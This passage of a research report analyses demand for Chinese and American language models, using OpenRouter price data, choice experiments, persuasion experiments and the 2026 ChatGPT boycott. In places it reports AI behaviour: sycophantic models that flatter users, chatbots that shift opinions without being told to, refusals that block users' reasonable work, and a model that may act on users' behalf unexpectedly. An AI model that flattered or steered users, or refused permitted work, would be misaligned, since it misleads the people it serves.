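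Lisk's other main result is that substitution is about 15 times stronger within the open and closed groups than between them, with a margin of error from 10 to 49 times. When the price of one product rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%.

Lisk chose these two groups in advance. Most of the popular open-weight models were Chinese and nearly all the closed ones were American, so dividing the models by nationality or price might have produced a similar result. One would expect the same division whether many customers refused Chinese models because of the models' values or needed a contract with an established supplier.

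### A large price cut in 2026

The summer of 2026 offered a rare chance to observe a large price change. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a half-price sale on two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) attributes these cuts partly to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. For most of the sale, Luna therefore cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less. OpenAI's best model, Sol, stayed at full price until 17 August.

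Compared with the weeks before the sale, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, while Sol's rose by about 11%. Adjusted for Sol's growth, these increases imply price elasticities of about −1.1 for Luna and −1.8 for Terra. Customers spent roughly 40% more on Luna even though each token cost a tenth as much.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of price. The models had been available for less than three weeks, when use of a new model often grows quickly anyway, and the sale also advertised them. Only 32% of the customers who used them during the sale kept using them in the six days that followed. Total daily use was still higher after the sale than during it, which OpenRouter (2026) says was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers who stayed. Luna also still cost 80% less after the sale than at its launch.

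About three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. OpenRouter doesn't say how much of that share came from Chinese models. Anthropic's traffic fell during the period while most other developers' traffic rose, which fits Lisk's finding that closed models compete mainly with each other.

### Why the older estimates do not explain the shift in 2026

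Lisk's data run from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. The shift towards Chinese models among American companies on OpenRouter became clear only in February 2026, so the data barely cover it. The other estimates in the table use data that end even earlier.

By Lisk's estimates, price alone can't explain the later growth in open-weight use. In the nested logit, if every open-weight model becomes 10% cheaper and closed models' prices stay the same, the ratio of open to closed use rises by only about 2%. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% to 78%, an almost eightfold increase in that ratio. To cause this increase, price cuts would have had to make open-weight models more than 99.9% cheaper relative to closed ones. According to Menlo Ventures, the average price of open-weight models fell by about two-thirds in a year, which by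 Lisk's estimate would have raised the ratio by only about a quarter.

Either customers became much more sensitive to price or something other than price changed, and probably both happened once open-weight models were good enough to run agents. Aubakirova and colleagues predicted in 2025 that price would matter more as the models became equally good. An elasticity from 2025 is therefore an unreliable basis for calculating how large a discount a Chinese model needs today.

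### What the higher price of closed models paid for

In mid-2025 most customers still paid far more than they apparently had to. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September of that year and found that closed models cost about six times as much as open-weight ones, yet handled about 80% of tokens and received about 96% of the revenue. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Demirer and colleagues found a similar price gap, with open-weight models costing 87% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still put the gap at about 90% in the paper's 2026 version.

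Some customers paid more for a model that scored worse. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming problems (52% to 46%). It cost 18 cents per million tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculate that if customers had replaced every such closed model with a better and cheaper open-weight one, they would have paid about 70% less on average. Across the whole market, they would have saved about $25 billion in 2025, assuming that OpenRouter's customers are typical.

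Nagle and Yue also compared open-weight and closed models with similar prices and test scores, and found that the open-weight ones had 63% to 88% less use. If the elasticity is about −1, an open-weight model would have needed a discount of the same size to match the closed model's use. That is a rough upper limit on the discount needed to make up for its values alone, unless buyers liked something else about open weights that partly offset the values. The true figure could be zero, because buyers have many other reasons to pay more for a closed model.

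| Possible reason to pay more for a closed American model | Does it also count against American open-weight models? | Does it disappear when an American host runs a Chinese model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and support | Yes | Partly |
| A contract with a supplier that accepts liability | Yes | Partly |
| Fit with the firm's existing software | Yes | No |
| Fear that data will reach China | No | Yes, if the buyer understands the arrangement |
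| Dislike of values in the Chinese model's weights | No | No |
| Habit, or not knowing about better models | Yes | No |

Nagle and Yue can't separate these reasons, because a customer who chooses GPT-4.1 over Qwen gets a different supplier, contract, data location and set of values all at once. Their open-weight group includes American models, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so dislike of Chinese values can't explain the whole difference. Ignorance probably explains some of it, because many of the savings were also available from cheaper closed models, and customers who overlooked those weren't avoiding Chinese values.

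### Switching costs and the use of several models

Some customers may have known about Qwen and decided that switching wasn't worth the trouble. Their stored conversations, permissions and prompts tie them to a model. Taboga also points to the work of fitting a new coding agent into the systems that test and release a firm's software, and of reconnecting the new model to databases and other companies' applications. OpenRouter makes it easy to send a request to a different model, but it doesn't rewrite the customer's prompts or tests. This may be one reason its customers still favoured closed models in 2025.

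Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of customers who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Customers who started later left sooner. The researchers think this is because customers stay with the first model that solves their problem and build their systems around it. DeepSeek's models kept fewer customers at first, but some of those who left came back a month or two later, probably after trying the alternatives, so DeepSeek's values did not keep those customers away.

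Firms that use several models at once should find it easier to move work between them. Using records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But a single model accounted for more than 90% of use at most of these firms, so the others were probably experiments. Most of the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm counted as using several models may have used only OpenAI's, which were likely to have similar values.

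Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek shows that a large enough saving can outweigh the cost of switching. If the start-up saved $3 million a year, one year's savings would have covered 150 moves at the $20,000 each assumed in the switching example. Even a $1 million move would have paid for itself in four months.

By the switching rule, Lindy must have expected any harm from DeepSeek's dispositions to be worth less than its savings after switching costs. Its concern about those dispositions could have been anywhere from zero to millions of dollars. Lindy is also an unusual case, because firms that consider such a move and decide against it seldom make the news. Smaller customers save less in total, but their savings can still be proportionally large. Taboga cites a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50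 cents with DeepSeek.

### Demand for a Chinese model without a deep discount

If buyers tolerate Chinese models only because they are very cheap, an expensive one should sell badly. DeepSeek's R1 couldn't test this in January 2025, because it cost a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is a better test. Taboga compares it with its competitors at the time, with prices in dollars per million tokens:

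| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the Intelligence Index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,630.52 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,752.55 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,442.81 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437.41 | 32.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712.45 | 176.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $639.87 | 52.0 |

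Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on the index. Its output price was 40% lower, but it generated about twice as many tokens as the median model, so running the whole set of tests cost only 35% less. It was also the slowest model in the table. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 could be too proactive when instructions were ambiguous and might make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Users did not choose this disposition, and it could affect ordinary work.

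Customers still wanted the model, and within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computers to serve them. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi models led open-weight spending in Menlo Ventures' survey of American companies. Demand for a Chinese model can evidently hold up when the discount is only about a third, rather than the 90% or more that R1 offered.

This doesn't show that customers would pay the full American price. Many of the new subscribers may have been in China, where customers have less access to American models, and some were probably just curious. The survey result also covers Moonshot's older models, and the companies spent little on open-weight models of any kind.

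Investors seem to have expected K3 to take customers mainly from other Chinese developers. Between 15 and 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, while contracts that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. This fits Lisk's finding that open-weight models compete mostly with each other. Taboga cautions that chip shares and the conflict between the United States and Iran were also moving markets that week.

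The opposite test is whether customers leave Chinese models when American ones become just as cheap. After the July price cut, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* listed Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, far below GLM-5.2. By late 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Yet open-weight models kept gaining share on OpenRouter until late November, so a lack of cheap American models can't be the whole reason customers chose them. Those customers may have found the small American models too weak for their work, or wanted weights that no company could withdraw.

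### The same weights from different hosts

Comparing demand for the same Chinese model on Chinese and American hosts would more clearly separate worries about data from worries about values. The model's weights give it the same dispositions on either host, but only the Chinese host's customers send their data to a Chinese company.

Suppose an American host charges 80 cents per million tokens for a DeepSeek model and a Chinese host charges 50 cents for the same model, with equal speed and reliability. If customers split evenly between them, they value the American host at 30 cents more. That premium would reflect data location, the host's contract and the absence of DeepSeek's own filters, but not the values in the weights, since both hosts run the same weights.

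The next step would be to compare the Chinese model with an equally capable American open-weight model on the same American host. Data location and contract would then be the same, so any remaining difference in demand could come from values, although brand and small differences in ability would still affect demand.

Much of the necessary data exists. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3. Demirer and colleagues collected the price, speed and data-retention policy of every host for each model on OpenRouter. From April 2025 on, they also collected the number of tokens that each model's ten largest hosts processed. They note that hosts also differ in nationality. Prices for identical weights vary widely, and faster hosts tend to charge more. The elasticity they report combines all hosts, so it doesn't show whether customers pay extra for an American host.

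A researcher running this test would have to exclude requests that OpenRouter assigned to a host by price, because the customer did not choose the host. Hosts can also change a model slightly, for example by storing its weights less precisely or limiting how much text it can read at once. The researcher would also need to know both who owns each host and where its servers are. A Chinese company may have servers outside China, and Taboga notes that Chinese law can require the company to cooperate with state intelligence wherever its servers are.

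Customers' mistaken beliefs are a harder problem. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their questions to a Chinese model even if they ran it on their own machines. Such an organisation would also avoid Qwen on an American host, and its fear about data would look like an objection to Qwen's values in the sales figures.

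## Experiments and surveys: whether people choose by values and are influenced by them

Sales figures combine a customer's reasons for avoiding Qwen, but experimenters can separate them by offering people products that differ only in ways the experimenters choose. Experiments can also test whether talking to a model changes people's opinions.

### How choice experiments put a price on a feature

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between invented products whose features vary at random. Researchers infer how much a feature matters to people, without asking them, from how often they give up something else, such as a low price, to get it.

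Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned such an experiment with about 5,000 American adults, each making ten choices. According to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists publish plans for experiments, the options differ in provider, performance score (between 60 and 90), limited or unlimited access, and monthly price. A participant might choose among ChatGPT with a score of 90 for $20, Gemini with 80 for $10, a free public assistant with 70, or none of them. Half the participants never see the public assistant, so the researchers can tell whether it takes customers from the private companies or attracts people who would otherwise choose none.

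The public assistant has one of two labels, "Provided by U.S. Digital Service" or "Sponsored by U.S. Digital Service, Powered by Google and OpenAI". If people will pay more for it under the second label, they presumably trust the two companies more than the government to build a model. A researcher could compare hosts of a Chinese model in the same way, using labels such as "Qwen, run by Alibaba" and "Qwen, run by Amazon". Lee and Yang's design has no Chinese provider, and their registry entry, last updated in January 2026, gives no results.

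Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, does report results, from 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two subscription plans, or could take neither. The plans differed in price and in whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, estimated how much each feature added to a plan's appeal:

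appeal = β_review × Review + β_train × Training + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price + ε

Review, Training and Ads are 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ε covers everything else that affects the choice. Dividing β_review by β_price gives the price cut that would make up for human review. A promise of no human review raised the chance that someone would choose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point, so the promise was worth about $11 a month.

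| Promise | Value per month | Choices in which people named it as the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

These values are the cancelling discounts introduced at the start, in dollars rather than percentages. If a plan with human review cost $10 a month less than an otherwise identical plan without it, slightly more than half of these users would still pay the extra $10 to avoid review. If the cheaper plan instead differed only by training on their conversations, most would take it.

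None of the three features is a political disposition, though sponsored answers come closest because someone other than the user has influenced what the model writes. People would pay $9.45 to avoid human review on ordinary tasks and $15.24 on highly sensitive ones, but they would pay no more to avoid sponsored answers on sensitive tasks than on ordinary ones. If they mainly feared that sponsors would mislead them, one would expect them to pay more when the task was sensitive. The $6.46 may therefore mostly reflect annoyance at advertising.

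Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, came closer to asking about values. They ran a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles, set in medicine, finance and education, with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. On average, people cared most about privacy, about justice and fairness (which includes freedom from bias), and about transparency, and less about sustainability and solidarity. But the largest group, which Carroll and colleagues call "ethically disengaged", had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. This group made up 47% of participants.

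If buyers of language models are similar, a developer could neglect bias and still compete for nearly half of them on price and quality. The other half might disagree about which biases to punish.

People seem to dislike the idea of a model that steers them, though not many bring it up. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, about twice as many as asked for anything else. The trait they most often rejected, mentioned by 18%, was influencing users' opinions, a category that included bias.

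No participant in these experiments had to choose between a cheap Chinese model and a more expensive American one. An experiment could offer this choice and tell half the participants how the Chinese model describes Taiwan. It would measure how large a discount people want for choosing the Chinese model, and how much of that discount depends on knowing how it describes Taiwan.

### What people say and what they pay for

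Participants in choice experiments don't have to pay for what they choose, so they may give privacy or politics more weight than they would when spending their own money. Zou cites a 2017 experiment by Athey, Catalini and Tucker, *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, in which small inconveniences and small rewards had more effect than people's stated preferences on whether they protected their personal data.

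Zou found a similar gap among users of AI assistants. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's owner trained its models on what they wrote. Out of five possible protective tools, such as deleting chat history, people who did know used 0.34 more than those who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a one-to-five scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools.

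Zou concludes that people are concerned but lack information. This may be right, though a survey can't establish it, because people determined to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy.

A model's political values resemble privacy in some ways. Buyers can't see the problem in ordinary use, and any harm comes later, but they see the low price at once. Many people would therefore probably accept a slanted model to save a little money, whatever they had said in surveys.

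In some ways people have even less reason to act on values than on privacy, since a slanted answer may mainly hurt someone else and no privacy setting can remove the slant. The main reason to doubt that people will act less on values is that they sometimes care more about their political views than about protecting their data.

### Choosing a disposition without knowing it

People can also favour a disposition nobody has told them about, because they enjoy the conversation more. Researchers have studied this mainly with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

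In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was a small version of Meta's Llama, and another was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two further on ratings of models' answers, which a larger group that included these participants had given two years earlier. Participants preferred the two further-trained models, which were also more sycophantic, wrote longer answers and tried harder to form a relationship with the user. A developer that trains on its customers' ratings could therefore make its model more sycophantic even though no customer asked for that.

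The training changed several things at once, so this doesn't show that people like flattery itself. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, changed only the instruction to be sycophantic. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and in some cases a chatbot to discuss them with. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the option a person was leaning towards than against it. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

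Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as flattering as users want. They tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found them, on average, about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time, so competition for users doesn't appear to be making models steadily more sycophantic.

Users can react to sycophancy even if they have no name for it, because it affects nearly every conversation. A model's position on Taiwan affects only conversations about Taiwan. People who ask about recipes and spreadsheets will rate the model the same whatever its position, so their ratings can't correct any slant in it.

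### What users say about Chinese models

Zou's survey suggests that few Americans rely mainly on a Chinese assistant. About 45% of AI users had heard of DeepSeek and 10% had used it in the past month, but only 0.6% relied on it most. For ChatGPT, 86% had used it in the past month and 58% relied on it most. Zou didn't ask whether people avoided DeepSeek because it was Chinese, and more than half of AI users had never heard of it.

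DeepSeek users seem content. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit groups about technology. On a five-point scale, 40 DeepSeek users rated their satisfaction with it at 3.78 on average, the same as for ChatGPT and almost the same as for Claude (3.80). They rated recommendations from other people as their most important reason for choosing it. The sample of DeepSeek users is small and drawn from enthusiasts, and the average excludes anyone driven away by DeepSeek's censorship. About 93% of the DeepSeek users also paid nothing, so their satisfaction doesn't show what they would pay.

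When Awan and colleagues asked about frustrations with AI, 26 of the 170 answers were complaints about censorship. These were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude rather than DeepSeek. Users complained that the models refused reasonable requests or got in the way of creative writing. They were evidently bothered more by refusals that interrupted their own work than by refusals on subjects they never raised.

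Some people do choose a model for its values. The survey's 26 Grok users rated its content policy as their most important reason for adopting it, at an average of 3.69 out of five. They wanted a model with fewer restrictions, and such customers would pay more for Grok because of its disposition.

The survey also asked people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25%. Of the 69 who answered, 30 said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. Counting only the 24 who said they would leave ChatGPT, the price elasticity is about −1.4, somewhat stronger than most of the estimates from OpenRouter. The figure is rough because it is easier to say you would leave than to do it.

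Using a model may lead people to trust it. Zou asked people which assistants they trusted most. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. If use does build trust, a low price could win over sceptics by getting them to try the model. But the people who tried Claude may already have trusted it, and one survey can't separate the two explanations.

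### Whether censorship matters to a business

Many of the users and technology writers who spoke to ChinaFile, or whose forum posts it quotes, consider Chinese censorship irrelevant to their work. One Reddit user wrote that nobody there cared about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, and that what mattered was "an equally good or superior product for cheaper". Carl Franzen of VentureBeat said that companies, too, adopt whatever solves their problem.

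Yaqiu Wang, of the University of Chicago, called this dismissiveness short-sighted. She told ChinaFile that censorship also affects the text a model learns from, so false information can "leak into non-political domains" and make the model less reliable. If she is right, even a retailer that never mentions China could get a less reliable model.

The broadest version of this argument has not held up well. In 2023 Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT. Three years later Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad set of tests, so censorship has evidently not severely limited the abilities those tests measure.

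Franzen's argument is reasonable for a company that processes shoe orders, but weaker for a travel agency, a news archive or a charity, which can't easily predict which ordinary requests will touch on a censored subject. DeepSeek has refused requests involving code for Falun Gong and a visit to the Great Wall, so censorship can affect programming and tourism.

### Whether a Chinese label makes a model less persuasive

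People might use DeepSeek for its price and still distrust what it writes about politics. If so, its wider use would do less to spread its values.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran an experiment in April 2026 with 403 American adults. Half read about an American model called DiscoveryAI, and half about a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Both were really OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant then debated the model for three rounds on one of two claims, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The researchers had told the model to argue against whatever the participant believed.

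The label did affect trust before the debate. People who read that the model was Chinese trusted its good intentions and integrity less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but considered it just as competent. This may help explain why Chinese models sell, since someone buying a coding tool mostly needs it to be competent.

The debate then moved people towards the model's position by about the same amount under both labels. Average agreement with the model, on a scale from 0 to 100 (full agreement), rose from 25 to 36, or 0.59 standard deviations. People also conceded points about equally often under both labels. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the model or its country, spread evenly across the two labels.

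Liu and colleagues dropped 40 people who couldn't recall details such as the model's name or country, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The study could rule out a difference between the labels larger than 0.28 standard deviations (roughly five points on the scale, or about half the average shift), but it was too small to rule out a modest effect. The data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one, according to a separate calculation.

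The size of the overall shift is less certain because every participant debated the model, which left no comparison group. Everyone also began on the opposite side of the scale from the model, so people who had carelessly chosen an extreme answer would tend to move towards the model's position when they answered again. This would affect both labels equally, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them.

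Liu and colleagues conclude that labels may offer weak protection against foreign influence. But their label gave only the model's nationality, with no warning of any particular slant. The two claims also weren't about China, so participants had little reason to suspect that a Chinese company would want to mislead them. A reader who knew that a model follows Beijing's line on Taiwan might well trust its answer about Taiwan less.

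An experiment suggests that the source of a video about China can affect how viewers respond to it. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok, which more than 8,500 Americans used for four minutes. Some saw videos by influencers who present China favourably, others saw Chinese state media, and a third group saw neither. The influencers made people view China more favourably, while the state media made them view it less favourably.

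The two kinds of video differed in content as well as source, so the backlash may have come from the official videos being unconvincing rather than from the state's name. If the result carries over to chatbots, an answer that reads like a government statement might put readers off, while a fluent answer that omits the main facts could persuade them. That would be a problem for buyers, because the second kind is also harder to detect in a test.

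### Models that nobody told to persuade

Companies don't usually instruct their customer service models to change anyone's political opinions, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six well-known models without instructing them to persuade. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans each to talk to one model, most about a policy question and the rest, as a comparison group, about travel. The models were DeepSeek V3.1 and five from American companies: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout.

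The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the model had changed their views. On questions about American politics, the typical answer moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement is expected because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. But the average changes tended to go in the same direction as in earlier experiments where citizens discussed the proposals with each other and with experts, and the travel group showed no such pattern.

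Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on opinions about taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the rules for chatbots. Participants rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and liked GPT-5 less. An American who switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek would apparently be influenced to much the same degree on these subjects. The experiment also shows that people who use only American models are influenced by dispositions they never chose. It didn't cover China, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek affects opinions about that country.

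A slanted chatbot can also influence people without making false statements. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave three chatbots the same facts about American defence spending. One framed them to support a smaller budget, one to support a larger budget, and one neutrally. On average, the 336 participants changed their preferred budgets in the direction of the framing, but some moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases.

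That experiment began with 514 people, and 178 of them dropped out, had connection problems or didn't finish. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the chatbots would look more persuasive than they were.

Wise and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models moved people's opinions and budget choices towards the bias, even when it conflicted with their party loyalty. People who noticed the bias were nearly as susceptible as those who didn't. A warning about bias could therefore reduce a model's sales but do little to protect the people who keep using it.

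The slant of a model's text is also not a reliable guide to its influence. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot mostly supported people's first instincts, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite instincts 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot's answers apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. A slanted answer about Taiwan might likewise teach a reader something true, although a reader who knows little about the subject can't tell which parts to believe.

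### From a short experiment to years of use

The participants in these experiments discussed politics because researchers paid them to. Most commercial use involves very different tasks, such as repairing code or answering airline customers' questions about lost bags.

Suppose a company's chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, each with a different person, and one in a thousand is about a subject on which the model is slanted. If each of those 10,000 people moves ten points on a 100-point scale, about as far as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the average across all users moves by only 0.01 points. A survey of all users would hardly detect that shift, even though 10,000 people had changed their minds. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, and the rate would be much higher for a news site's chatbot than for an airline's.

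Personal assistants are a more likely route for influence. In Zou's survey, 81% to 89% of users in each age group used an assistant to look up information, and roughly a third used one for companionship. Few of those Americans relied on DeepSeek, so for now they are mainly exposed to the dispositions of American models. This would be different in countries where DeepSeek is popular.

Researchers also know little about how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the debate. Wise and colleagues describe a large experiment, reported in Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which some effects lasted for weeks. The most persuasive answers contained a lot of information, though greater persuasiveness sometimes came with lower accuracy. Post-training and prompts affected persuasiveness more than model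 size did, which suggests that a small, cheap model could be quite persuasive if its developer or host wanted it to be.

Years of use could strengthen or weaken the effect. Wise and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glickman and Sharot in which people who repeatedly used a slightly biased AI became more biased over time and often underestimated its influence on them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's more reassuring results, people who used AI at least weekly seemed better than others at getting something useful from a sycophantic chatbot, perhaps because they had learned to expect flattery and allow for it.

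Users can make such an allowance only for a slant they know about. Flattery turns up in almost every conversation, so people have many chances to notice it. Someone who asks about Taiwan once a year has very few chances to notice a slant in the answers, and may never discover that another model would have answered differently. Researchers could measure the long-term effect by assigning people different assistants for a year and surveying their opinions at intervals. They would need a very large sample, because most participants would seldom ask about the subjects on which the assistants' answers differ.

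## Events: what happened to use after bad news, warnings and bans

Public controversies are the closest thing to an experiment on how real buyers react to a model's values. When millions of people learn something unwelcome about a model in the same week, researchers can compare its use before and after. The comparison is fair only if little else changed at the time, which is rarely true because AI companies so often release models, cut prices and advertise.

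### The boycott of ChatGPT

On Friday 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same restrictions, but some users accused OpenAI of opportunism and called for a boycott.

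Lee (2026) measured the reaction in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, using estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

The 295% figure is the one-day rise in deletions of the ChatGPT app, not the share of users lost. Suppose one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would make that about four in a thousand, an extra loss of 0.3% of users. If uninstalls then stayed at three times the normal rate until 15 March, the extra loss would be about 3%. Even that may be too high, because people who delete the app can still use the website or reinstall it later. According to Lee, ChatGPT had only 2%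 fewer daily American users than the week before. Claude's growth looked dramatic partly because its mobile audience was small, one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's.

The campaign behind the boycott, QuitGPT, claimed far more. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* records 1.5 million participants. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* gives the campaign's figures as 2.5 million participants, of whom 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. By June the campaign claimed four million, a total based on website signatures, social media shares and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed, shared a post and deleted the app might be counted three times. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the non-profit Psst.org, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000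 cancellations, which Psst.org had not verified. ChatGPT had more than 50 million subscribers just before the boycott, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), so 200,000 would be about 0.4% of them and 1.5 million about 3%.

Several other things had annoyed ChatGPT's users that winter. QuitGPT began before the Pentagon agreement, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. OpenAI had started to put adverts in ChatGPT, and Anthropic had mocked the decision in its Super Bowl adverts. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's app store before those adverts, then rose into the top ten and stayed there. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, a model with devoted users,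 two weeks before the agreement.

ChatGPT was already losing share and Claude was already growing before the dispute. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites estimates that ChatGPT's share of the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Claude's website had 203 million visits in January, 288 million in February and 722 million in March. Almost all of the February increase came before the dispute, but the March increase was so much larger that the dispute probably caused a good part of it.

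TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the visits chatbots send to other websites rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, then slipped to 2.66% in April, so Claude kept almost nine-tenths of its gain. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, based on card payments by about 28 million American consumers, roughly 75% more people were paying for Claude by mid-May than in January. Anthropic had also launched several new products, so this increase can't all be attributed to the boycott.

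Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that Claude led ChatGPT in downloads only from 1 to 5 March, though ChatGPT's lead stayed narrower after it recovered than it had been before. Uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about 200% above average. The app still reached a billion monthly users in May.

Five months after the agreement, the boycott had had little visible effect on ChatGPT's worldwide growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* gives 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. At the end of July, CTV News reported that OpenAI had passed one billion active users. The company added about 100 million users in both the five months before the boycott and the five months after it. However, the July figure also covers OpenAI's other products, and losses in the United States might not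 show in a worldwide total. OpenAI had already missed its original target date for a billion users when the boycott began, so the delay isn't evidence that the boycott worked.

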